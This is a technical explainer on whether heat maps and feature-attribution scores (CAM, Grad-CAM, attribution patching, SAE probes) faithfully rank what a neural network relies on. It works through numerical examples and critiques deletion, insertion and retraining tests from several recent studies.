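Even in a linear network, raw activation can rank groups wrongly. Suppose group P has two features with activations 8 and 6 and weights 0.1 and −0.1, and group Q has two features with activations 2 and 1 and weights 1.5 and 1.0.

| Group | Total activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 + 6 = 14 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Q | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 |

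P ranks first by activation, but setting Q to zero changes the output twenty times as much as setting P to zero. P's weights are small, and its two contributions nearly cancel.

Raw activation ranks groups correctly when the weights are similar enough. If all activations are zero or more and all weights lie between positive numbers m and M, one group contributes more than another whenever its total activation is more than M/m times as large. With weights between 0.5 and 1, for example, a total more than twice as large is enough. The negative weight in P rules out any such guarantee.

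Attention pooling over the patches of a slide adds a further complication. Suppose a linear classifier follows the average, and let cᵢ be the evidence in patch i, meaning the score the classifier would give that patch alone, leaving out any constant. The slide's score is s = Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ. If we delete patch j, the remaining attention weights grow so that they still add up to one, and the score falls by

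αⱼ(cⱼ − s) / (1 − αⱼ).

Deleting a patch with a high attention weight doesn't change the slide's score if the patch's evidence equals that score. Take three patches with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and evidence of 2, 1 and 5, which give a weighted average score of 2. Deleting the most attended patch leaves the score at 2. Deleting the second raises it to 2.43, and only deleting the least attended patch lowers it, to 1.67.

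### From the exact map to the published one

Published heat maps are usually processed further. Draelos and Carin describe the standard practice of setting negative values to zero (ReLU) and rescaling the rest to between 0 and 1. ReLU can reverse the ranking of two regions. Suppose one region has two cells, valued 6 and −5, and another has one cell, valued 3. The second region contributes more (3 against 1), but after ReLU the first has the higher sum (6 against 3).

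Rescaling never changes the order of single cells, but it can change the order of regions if the lowest value is not zero. For example, on a map whose lowest value is −1, a region of two cells that each have a value of 3 sums to 6, and a region of ten cells that each have a value of 0.5 sums to 5. Subtracting the lowest value adds 1 to every cell, which changes the sums to 8 and 15.

The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, causes a less visible problem because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the earlier example, the fur and ear channels had total activations of 40 and 10 and contributed 4 and 8 to "dog", leaving out the factor of 1/Z. Adding 1 to the fur channel's weight for every class raises all of an image's logits equally, so its probabilities stay the same. But fur's contribution to "dog" rises from 4 to 44, so fur now ranks first.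 *Beyond Softmax* (2025) uses this shift to show that networks with identical outputs can have very different maps.

Both maps are correct about the "dog" logit, which would fall by 44 without the fur channel. They disagree because much of that fall is common to all classes and does not affect which class scores highest. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) removes the common part with a contrastive map, which explains why the network favours one class over another. If the original weights for "cat" are 0.2 for fur and 0.1 for ears, fur contributes −4 and ears contribute 7 to the margin between "dog" and "cat", both before and after the shift. The ranking then applies to that pair of classes, and comparing "dog" with a different class could change it.

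### Cells that see beyond their own patch

CAM is exact for cells in the network's last layer, but readers see a heat map over an image. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image, which treats each cell as a summary of the pixels beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a cell's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it, can be much larger than the square the cell covers on the map. In the worst case, the map assigns no importance to the pixel responsible for the prediction.

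*FAME* (2026) found signs of this in face-recognition networks. In a shallow network, each cell drew on a fixed area of the picture, while in two deeper ones, cells in the top rows drew information from the centre of the face. This evidence is only as reliable as FAME's own method for tracing cells back to pixels.

The problem can be worse in vision transformers, where every patch can exchange information with every other. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined patch tokens whose activation vectors had unusually large norms. A classifier given one token from each image was much more accurate with one of these than with an ordinary token, which suggests that they hold information about the whole image. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), such tokens appear in areas with little information, such as uniform background. Ranking patches by raw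 activation could therefore put an empty patch of sky first.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* also traces the large norms to a few neurons and shows that researchers can move the norms to other positions. Moving them onto misleading text in a picture made a model 43% more robust to that text. If the strongest activation can move without any change to the picture, its position is poor evidence of where the information came from.

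*Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes giving the model extra tokens, called registers, to store global information. This cleans up the patches, but the class token can then draw on the registers too. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the final summary of the image may therefore no longer be a weighted average of local patches alone. A map over the patches would then leave out part of what the prediction depends on.

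### Why group effects need not add up

In a linear network, the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members. This fails when features interact. The table shows three networks, each with two features, a and b, that both have an activation of 1. For each network, it gives the fall in output when we set one or both features to zero.

| Output | Fall without a | Fall without b | Fall without both |
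|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum behaves like the model that could detect a tumour from either of two regions, and the product behaves like the model that needed both. The activations are the same in all three cases, so no score computed from them alone could distinguish the cases.

Removing features one at a time can also rank groups wrongly. Suppose the output is max(a, b) + 0.3c and all three activations are 1. Removing c lowers the output by 0.3, while removing only a or only b leaves it unchanged, so c ranks first. But removing a and b together lowers the output by 1.

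You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how well any list of single-feature scores can do in such cases. Give feature i a score tᵢ. For a set S of features, the scores predict that the output will fall by Σ tᵢ, summed over S, when we delete S. The deletion error is the gap between this prediction and the actual fall:

deletion error = |F(x) − F(x without S) − Σ tᵢ|.

The insertion error compares the same sum with the rise in output when we start with every feature at zero and restore only S. To get the total error, You and colleagues add up the gaps over all 2ᵈ subsets of d features.

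The simplest example from You and colleagues is a product of d features that are all 1. With two features, deleting either one lowers the output by 1, so both scores should be 1. But deleting both also lowers it by 1, so the scores should add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 1. For larger products, they write the search for the best scores as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which a computer can calculate a lower bound. They prove that no scores can have a total deletion error below this bound.

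For 2 to 20 features, the bound closely followed an exponential curve. Weiqiu You and colleagues conjecture that this growth continues beyond 20. An earlier version of their paper, *Sum-of-Parts Models*, presented the fitted curves as theorems for up to 20 features.

The total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset shrinks. With ten features, the best scores are 0.2 each, and the errors add up to 251 over 1,024 subsets, or about 0.25 per subset. With twenty features, the total is 184,755 over 1,048,576 subsets, or about 0.18 per subset. That is still a large error for an output that can only be 0 or 1.

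The insertion test is much easier to pass for a product. If every score is zero, the prediction is wrong only when all the features are present, so the total error is 1. Scores that give no information about the features can therefore still have a low insertion error.

You et al. then add two products that share features. They split the features into three equal sets, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and define the output as the product of all features in S₁ and S₂ plus the product of all features in S₂ and S₃. They prove a lower bound on the total insertion error and again conjecture exponential growth. The average error is again tiny. With 18 features, scores of zero give a total error of 128 over 262,144 subsets.

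Scoring groups removes these errors. A group's score counts towards an insertion only if all its members are present, and towards a deletion if any member is missing. A single product needs one group with a score of 1. The sum of two products needs two overlapping groups, S₁ with S₂ and S₂ with S₃, each with a score of 1. In general, You et al. prove that for a polynomial with m terms, each involving a different set of features, m groups are enough to bring both errors to zero.

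The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but these groups must match how the features interact. A block of neighbouring channels, or a cluster of channels with similar maps, may not. The list of groups may also be long, since a function of d on–off features can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 non-constant terms.

Even perfect group scores do not always rank groups by the effect of removing them. For features that are 0 or 1, max(a, b) equals a + b − ab, which gives three groups: a alone with a score of 1, b alone with a score of 1, and the pair with a score of −1. When both features are 1, removing a also removes the pair's contribution, so the output changes by 1 − 1 = 0 even though a has a score of 1.

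Weiqiu You and colleagues also build models in which the group scores are exact by design. The model selects groups of input features, a pretrained network makes a prediction from each group separately, and the final output is a weighted sum of these predictions. These models lose some accuracy, as did the networks that Zhou and colleagues retrained for CAM. In the earlier version of the work, the model scored 88.8% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 91.6% for the original network.

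### Attribution as a first-order approximation

To explain an existing network, researchers can remove features one at a time, but each feature needs a separate run. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an SAE with two million features, so removing each one would take too much compute. Attribution estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation.

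Let F be the output, a the current activation, and δ the change that an ablation makes to it. If g is the gradient of F with respect to a, then for a small change

F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + g·δ.

Zero ablation changes the activation a by δ = −a, so the estimated fall in output is g·a. Mean ablation replaces a with its average ā, so the estimated fall is g·(a − ā). Under either rule, a feature scores high only if its gradient g is sizeable and its activation is away from the replacement value, but ranking by activation level leaves out the gradient.

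In a linear network, the gradients are the weights, so the estimate is exact. Attribution gives P and Q their true contributions of 0.2 and 4.0. HiResCAM applies the same calculation to the cells of an image map.

The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the flat part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as an example. If a sigmoid's only input is a feature with an activation of 8, the output is 0.9997, and setting the feature to zero lowers it to 0.5. But the gradient at 8 is only 0.0003, so attribution predicts a fall of 0.003 instead of 0.5. Attribution would therefore rank a feature with a linear effect of only 0.1 far above this one.

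Attribution can also overestimate an effect. If the output is max(a, b), with a = 1.1 and b = 1, the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b, so the predicted fall from setting a to zero is 1.1. The output actually falls by 0.1, because the maximum is then b.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the size of the error. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, then

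true change − estimated change = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

This requires the output to have continuous second derivatives along the path from a to a + δ. If those derivatives change at a rate of at most L, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. For an output of a² with a = 3, zero ablation lowers the output by 9, but attribution predicts a fall of 18. Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ, which equals 9, corrects the predicted fall to 9.

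If several features change at once, H also contains terms for each pair. When the output is a × b and both activations are 1, attribution correctly predicts that removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1. Adding the two predictions gives a fall of 2 for removing both, which the pair term reduces to 1. A ranking of single features can therefore be accurate even when the sums for groups are wrong.

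Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the layers after the altered component. Across three families of language models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2, one attention head that responds to repeated words ranked 7th by its actual effect but 27th by attribution. Adding the second-derivative term raised its attribution rank to 12th.

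The correction can increase the error when the change is large. On the same name-completion task in another model, Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five most influential components from 22% to 47% of the full range of effects. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting at each one lowered the error to 18%.

### What recorded activations leave open

Researchers calculate activation rankings from recordings of what the model did on a set of prompts, without using gradients. They calculate correlations between a feature's activation and the model's behaviour the same way. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such recordings generally do not determine what an intervention would do.

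Suppose we record two features on two prompts. Feature a has activations of 1 and 2, feature b has an activation of 3 both times, and the outputs are 1 and 2. These data fit a network that outputs a, and also one that outputs a + 5(b − 3). Because b is always 3, both networks produce the same recordings, so no average, correlation or activation ranking computed from them can distinguish the two. But setting b to zero changes nothing in the first network and lowers the output by 15 in the second.

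Proposition 1 generalises this example. Let H be the vector of all recorded activations on a prompt, Δ(H) the change that an intervention adds to it, and ū the average change over prompts. Averaged over prompts, the first-order effect on the output is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)],

where ∇F is the gradient and a negative value means that the output falls. Let V be the set of directions that can be built from differences between recorded activations. We can add to F any linear function that varies only at right angles to V, chosen to be zero at the recorded activations, without changing a single recorded output. If ū does not lie entirely within V, suitable choices of that function make α(Δ) any number at all, positive or negative.

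The proof assumes that the later layers compute a fixed, smooth function that grows no faster than some polynomial, and that the intervention adds its change to the activations without altering the SAE's reconstruction error. The recorded target must be a linear function of the model's output, plus noise that averages to zero. The gradients and activation changes must have finite mean squares, and the set of functions under consideration must include F plus any linear function.

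The proposition depends heavily on that last assumption. A trained network is one particular function, and anyone with its weights can calculate the gradient or run the ablation, so the proposition limits only what researchers can conclude from recordings alone. It also no longer applies if the prompts vary enough for V to include every direction. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. None of these groups had more than 11 prompts in the evaluation data, so V had at most ten dimensions.

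Theorem 1 explains why a prediction based on association can differ from the first-order effect. A linear probe fits a straight line, or its equivalent in several dimensions, that predicts the recorded target Y from some summary AH of the activations. The summary might be one feature's value at the last token. Multiplying the fitted slope by the average change in the summary gives the probe's prediction, ρ(Δ). Guo and colleagues prove that

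ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e.

In the table, Σ is the covariance matrix of H and γ is the average gradient. The vector ū′ = Aᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aū represents the average change as measured by the probe, and v = Σū′ is the pattern of activations that tends to accompany that measurement.

| Term | Formula | What it compares | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, s | ū′ᵀ[cov(H, Y) − Σγ] | The slope across prompts and the average local gradient | F is linear apart from a constant, or H follows a normal distribution with an invertible Σ |
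| Omitted-variable term, c | (v − ū)ᵀγ | The activations that move with the probe's reading and those that the intervention changes | The two patterns match, or their difference has no average first-order effect |
| Edit–gradient covariance, e | E[(Δ(H) − ū)ᵀ(∇F(H) − γ)] | Variation in the size of the change and variation in the model's sensitivity | The change is the same on every prompt |

The theorem makes the same assumptions about the network and the target. It also requires that H, the gradient and the change have finite mean squares, and that the probe's summary vary across prompts in every direction it measures.

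Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. In the example for the Stein residual, an activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. In the example for the omitted-variable term, two features always have the same activation, and the output equals the second one. A probe on the first feature has a slope of 1, although changing that feature alone does not change the output.

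The omitted-variable term also matters when a probe reads only the last token. If a feature is active earlier in the prompt but never at the last token, the probe predicts that ablating it will have no effect, whatever the real effect is.

The edit–gradient covariance matters for ablation because removing a feature changes the activation a lot where the feature was strong and not at all where it was inactive. In the example, an activation H is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the output is H²/4, and the intervention sets H to zero. The probe predicts an average output change of −½, while first-order attribution gives −1. The true change is 0 in one case and −1 in the other, an average of −½, so the probe happens to be right here and attribution is wrong by a factor of two. Guo and colleagues found a large difference between ρ(Δ) and α(Δ) in four language models, but such a difference does not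 by itself show which is closer to the result of a full ablation.

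## Removing and restoring the highlighted regions

Researchers test heat maps by intervening on the input, because recorded activations do not determine what an intervention would do. They remove the regions that a map highlights, run the network again, and compare the change with the effect of removing other regions.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, researchers remove regions in ranked order, starting with the highest score, and plot the network's confidence in a class after each step. To draw an insertion curve, they start with everything removed and restore the regions in the same order. If the ranking is good, confidence falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The area under the curve summarises each test in one number. A low deletion area and a high insertion area suggest a good ranking.

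Suppose an image has four regions of equal size. Removing them in one map's order lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, and its average height is the mean of the values at its two ends, so the area under the curve is (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.375. Removing the same regions in another map's order lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.6. Both curves start with the full image and end with the empty one, so the areas differ only because of the order.

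Deletion tests whether the top-ranked regions are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If a model can detect a tumour from either of two regions, a map that ranks them first and second does well on insertion, because restoring the first region is enough to recover the model's confidence. It does less well on deletion, because removing only the first region doesn't change the confidence.

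In that example, the entire drop occurs when the second region is removed. Each step after the first measures a region's effect when all higher-ranked regions are already missing. A low area under the deletion curve therefore supports the order as a whole, but it does not show that each region matters more than the one ranked below it. To compare two regions, researchers have to remove each one alone.

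Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, point out that the top n regions of a ranking can be the best set of n regions for every n only if each best set contains the previous one. They call this property monotonicity and accept that it is unrealistic for many real models. Suppose region A gives the highest confidence of any single region, 0.6, and regions B and C together give the highest of any pair, 0.9. The best pair leaves out A, so a ranking that puts A first cannot have the best pair as its top two.

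If the deletion and insertion tests use the same replacement value, deleting regions in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the opposite order. A random order is still random when reversed, so a random control should have about the same area under the curve on both tests. If a study reports very different areas, the two tests probably used different replacement values.

### Regions of different sizes

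Giving every region the same width on the horizontal axis is fair only if the regions are the same size. Suppose one region covers 70% of an image, three others cover 10% each, and one of the small regions contains the tumour. Removing the large region first lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.2, because little of the image is left, and removing the tumour region next lowers it to 0.1. Removing the tumour region first lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, and removing the large region next lowers it to 0.1. In both cases, the confidence stays at 0.1 as the other two regions are removed.

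| Order of removal | Deletion area with equal steps | Deletion area by share of image removed |
|---|---|---|
| Large region, tumour region, the other two | 0.225 | 0.42 |
| Tumour region, large region, the other two | 0.25 | 0.22 |

When each removed region counts as one equal step on the horizontal axis, the order that starts with the largest region scores best. When the axis shows how much of the image has been removed, the order that starts with the tumour scores best by a wide margin. Researchers can also use size-matched controls, comparing each region's effect with that of random regions of the same size and a similar shape.

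In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) ranked six tissue layers, which differ greatly in size, in three-dimensional ultrasound scans of the lower back. They used a network that detects myofascial pain (pain from muscles and the connective tissue around them). They had 2,613 conventional scans from 113 people, 1,392 of them paired with a matching scan of tissue stiffness. To score a layer, they set all of its voxels to zero and recorded the absolute change in the logit. The score therefore measures importance, whereas Grad-CAM and similar methods would have to predict it from activations.

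In the conventional scans, the deep fascial membrane scored highest at 0.420, followed by muscle at 0.279 and deep fat at 0.209. When Zeng and colleagues divided each score by the layer's volume, the dermis ranked first and muscle fell from second place to last. The first ranking reflects the effect of removing a whole layer and the second the effect per voxel. In the stiffness scans, muscle ranked first by both measures.

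Zeng and colleagues then compared their ranking with those from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They removed layers from the full scan in ranked order, added them to an empty scan in the same order, and recorded the logit. Their ranking had an insertion area of 1.384 and a deletion area of 0.839 (logits can exceed one), and it did better than all three methods on both tests.

This is weak evidence that the other methods rank layers badly in general. Zeng and colleagues computed their scores by zeroing layers, and the test also zeroes layers, so the first deletion step repeats the measurement behind the score. Every layer has the same width on the curves, whether it is a thin membrane or a thick muscle, and the comparison includes neither a random order nor an order by size. Zeng and colleagues could also have computed an exact benchmark, because six layers have only 64 subsets,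 and 64 runs per scan would have given the area under the curve for all 720 possible orders.

Zeng and colleagues also removed layers in pairs. They interpret a joint effect larger than the sum of the two separate effects as synergy, and a smaller one as redundancy. These labels can be backwards for removal. In the earlier examples, the joint effect was larger than the sum for max(a, b), where either feature can replace the other, and smaller for a × b, where the output requires both. The larger joint effect they found for the deep fascial membrane and muscle in stiffness scans could therefore mean that the network can use either one.

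Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, avoided the size problem by cutting each image into squares of 33 by 33 pixels and ranking them by their mean activation in the map. They covered the top squares one after another, up to 30 of the roughly 225 in an image, and recorded the relative fall in the network's confidence. The images were retinal photographs, cross-sectional retinal scans and chest X-rays.

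Soft-CAM networks compute a map for each class and average it to get the class's logit. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, already ends with averaging and one linear layer, so its Soft-CAM map is essentially a CAM. A sparse version adds a training penalty that pushes most map values towards zero. The table shows deletion areas after 30 squares for ResNet-50, where lower is better. Guided backpropagation, the strongest competitor on both kinds of retinal image, passes only positive gradients back to the pixels.

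| Method | Retinal photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Soft-CAM | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Soft-CAM | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The sparse version of Soft-CAM did much better than the other methods on retinal scans, but both versions did worse than all five competing methods on retinal photographs. On chest X-rays, covering the top-ranked squares hardly changed the model's confidence, whichever method ranked them.

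Even the large difference on retinal scans doesn't establish that the sparse maps are more faithful, because Djoumessi and Berens tested the Soft-CAM maps on Soft-CAM networks and the other maps on ordinary ones. A network trained with the sparsity penalty may rely on fewer squares, in which case its confidence would fall faster under any reasonable ranking. Testing every method on the same sparse network would separate the two explanations. The results also don't include a random order, so they don't show how far confidence would have fallen with 30 random squares covered.

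### Finding the object is a different test

Group-CAM, which weights blocks of channels by their effect on a blurred image, did well on insertion. Zhang and colleagues computed deletion and insertion curves for VGG19 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For deletion, they replaced 3.6% of the pixels at each step with pixels from a heavily blurred copy. For insertion, they started with the blurred copy and restored the original pixels at the same rate.

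They also ran the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The table includes three other methods. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting class score. XRAI scores segments of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights locations separately. All figures are percentages.

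| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Pointing-game accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-CAM | 56.8 | 12.3 | 57.5 |
| Score-CAM | 55.1 | 11.5 | 51.0 |
| RISE | 54.0 | 11.7 | 54.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.5 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.0 | 14.8 | 57.2 |
| XRAI | 43.1 | 15.8 | 55.1 |

Group-CAM came first on insertion and third on deletion. Zhang and colleagues write that only XRAI beat it on deletion, but in their results, Score-CAM and RISE ranked ahead of it and XRAI ranked last. They calculate an overall score by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Group-CAM scores slightly higher than Score-CAM on this measure (44.5 against 43.6), but the overall score doesn't show that Score-CAM did better on deletion.

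Using more groups also helped only on insertion. On the first 5,000 images, going from one group to 32 raised the insertion area from 61.72 to 65.48, while the deletion area rose slightly from 11.21 to 11.31. Splitting the channels helped Group-CAM find regions that were sufficient for the prediction, but not regions that were more necessary.

Score-CAM had the best deletion area but the lowest accuracy in the pointing game. Grad-CAM++ was second in the pointing game and second to last on both curves. These results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used a different network and different photographs for the pointing game. Even with the same network and photographs, the rankings could differ because the pointing game measures plausibility. A faithful map counts as a miss if the network relies most on something outside the object.

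Djoumessi and Berens found the same disagreement between lesion overlap and deletion results within a single network. On retinal photographs classified by VGG-16, 65% of the top 30 squares from Grad-CAM overlapped with lesions that clinicians had marked, compared with 43% for guided backpropagation. But covering the squares chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the network's confidence more. The area under its deletion curve was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for Grad-CAM.

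### When removal creates an unnatural image

The main objection to these curves is that removing part of an image produces a picture unlike any in the network's training data. The network's confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, regardless of what evidence the missing part contained. Black squares add sharp edges, and blur can look like a camera fault or the texture of diseased tissue.

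Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Their dataset had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and they kept 116 for testing. They compared seven kinds of map, removing image patches in steps of 5% and recording the network's confidence.

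Patches were removed in four ways. Black replacement used an intensity far below any in the test scans, and white replacement used one far above. Minimum-intensity replacement used the lowest value in the scan itself. Attention masking left the pixels unchanged but blocked the patch inside the transformer, so that no other position could draw information from it. The table gives the deletion areas for class-specific maps. Gradient attention rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients.

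| Ranking | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped with that of the random ranking. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 (interval 0.314 to 0.358) and the random ranking scored 0.512 (0.479 to 0.546). Most of the change came from the random ranking. Black patches lowered the network's confidence at almost the same rate wherever they were placed, and the average was close to the one third expected from guessing among three classes. Tests with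 black patches alone could have led a researcher to conclude that Grad-CAM was no better than a random ranking on this network.

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the choice of removal method mainly changed how far the maps stood out from random. It had less effect on the ranking of the methods, although they conclude that the ranking depends strongly on how patches are removed. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM lead in every column, differ by at most 0.01, and have overlapping intervals, while HiResCAM comes last in every column. The paper is inconsistent about the order at the bottom, because it also gives GMAR's areas under attention masking as 0.445 and 0.447, which would put GMAR below HiResCAM.

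The proof that HiResCAM's values are exact contributions requires a single linear layer after the activations. This network instead passes the activations through a second transformer that combines the slices of the scan, so HiResCAM's low position does not contradict the proof.

Insertion with attention masking gave similar results, with areas of 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for gradient attention rollout and 0.505 for the random ranking. The random ranking's deletion area was nearly the same, at 0.512, as it should be when both tests remove patches in the same way. Over the first 30% of removals, which matter most to someone looking at the brightest part of a map, gradient attention rollout had a slightly lower deletion area than Grad-CAM (0.110 against 0.117), but the intervals again overlapped.

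The study also tested two maps that ignore the class, last-layer attention and attention rollout. Their deletion areas were 0.407 and 0.413, better than random but worse than the leading maps. To see whether class information explained the gap, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than both attention maps. Much of its advantage on this network seems to come from class-specific information, although taking absolute values may also have made the averaged map worse.

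The maps' appearance was a poor guide to these results. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific maps highlight the lesion, but the methods that produced them had very different deletion areas over the whole test set. The study covers one task and one kind of network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Low accuracy does not invalidate a test of what the network relies on, but the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network.

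Møller and colleagues found a similar pattern for ConvNeXt, a network trained on ordinary photographs. They scored each map by the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve. RISE scored higher than integrated gradients by 0.128 when they replaced pixels with noise, 0.076 with zeros and 0.038 with blur. RISE scored higher each time, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement value.

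Attention masking removes patches without introducing strange pixels, but it only works in networks that can leave out a patch. A convolutional network needs a number at every location. A transformer may respond oddly when most of its patches are missing if its training included few or no such inputs.

### Retraining and more natural replacements

In ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers remove the highest-ranked parts of the images, train a new network on what is left, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new network has learned from altered images, so their unfamiliarity is no longer a good explanation for the drop. Hooker and colleagues proposed this test and found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings, as Poolpol and colleagues recount.

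However, this result describes the retrained network. Suppose the original network recognises a disease from a spot on the left of a leaf and ignores an equally informative spot on the right. A faithful map highlights the left spot. If researchers remove that spot and retrain, the new network can learn to use the right spot and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map appears to have failed. ROAR measures whether the removed regions contained information that the rest of the image cannot replace, which depends on the data as much as on the original network.

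Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing seven maps at four levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination, requires training 84 networks. The shape of the removed regions can still reveal information. If a map always covers the hand in a picture of sign language, the black shape left behind may be enough for the new network to recognise the sign.

ROAD keeps the original network and is designed to make the replacement look natural. Poolpol and colleagues describe it as a response to evidence that fixed replacement values can distort results. One could, for instance, estimate each missing pixel from its neighbours, which leaves no hard edges and makes the shape of the removed region harder to detect.

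A good estimate of the removed pixels can put the evidence back. If mildew covers a whole leaf, an estimate based on the pixels around the hole fills it with more mildew, and the network's confidence does not change. This shows that the region added little to the evidence around it, but not that the network ignored the region. The estimate can also introduce evidence for another class. Researchers who use such replacements are therefore testing both the map and the estimation method, and repeating the test with a second estimation method would help to separate their effects.

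### Why Grad-CAM passed on hands and failed on leaves

Two 2026 studies with shared authors tested Grad-CAM on small convolutional networks and got opposite results on deletion. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used a network that recognises 38 hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) used one that recognises healthy and diseased crops, mostly from pictures of leaves. Both studies averaged the curves for the maps over 200 images.

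| Ranking | Deletion, hands | Insertion, hands | Deletion, leaves | Insertion, leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | 0.225 | 0.902 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 0.340 | 0.925 |

On hands, Grad-CAM did clearly better than the random ranking on both tests. On leaves, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the confidence more slowly than removing them at random. Restoring them in Grad-CAM's order was slightly better than restoring them at random.

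Mandal and colleagues attribute this to where the evidence lies in the image. A hand takes up a small part of the picture, so removing it leaves clothes and furniture, which don't help identify the sign. A leaf fills most of the frame and may show disease all over, so removing the brightest part of the map leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere. The highlighted part of the leaf would then be sufficient but not necessary, like one of two interchangeable tumour regions.

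The random control adds a further difficulty because it differs from the Grad-CAM map in the shape of the regions removed as well as their location. Removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order takes out solid patches, while removing them in random order scatters the damage. After 10% of the pixels are gone, the random ranking has changed about 26 of the 256 pixels in every 16-by-16 square, so no part of the leaf is intact, whereas the Grad-CAM ranking has left most of the leaf untouched.

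This could matter a lot for the leaf network, because noise lowers its accuracy far more than blur does. When Mandal and colleagues added noise to whole images at five levels of severity, average accuracy fell by 36.20 percentage points. Blurring the images lowered accuracy by 9.18 points. Scattered replacement pixels resemble noise, so the network may have reacted to the speckled texture.

The deletion and insertion areas for the random ranking suggest that the replacement pixels were conspicuous. The two areas should be about equal if both tests used the same replacement value, but on leaves they are 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. Both papers mention a blurred baseline, but probably only insertion used it. Deletion probably used a constant, following the common practice that Møller and colleagues describe, which sets removed pixels to zero. A fairer control would remove random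 patches with the same sizes and shapes as the highlighted ones, for example by shifting or rotating the map.

Mandal and colleagues treat insertion as the more informative test for leaves and conclude that the highlighted regions carry the evidence the network uses. The insertion results only weakly support this conclusion. Grad-CAM's advantage over random is 0.030, the random control used only 50 images, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the difference. The random ranking already had an insertion area of 0.902, which left little room for any map to do better. Grad-CAM's top regions may be enough for the prediction on leaves, but this test gives no evidence that they are necessary.

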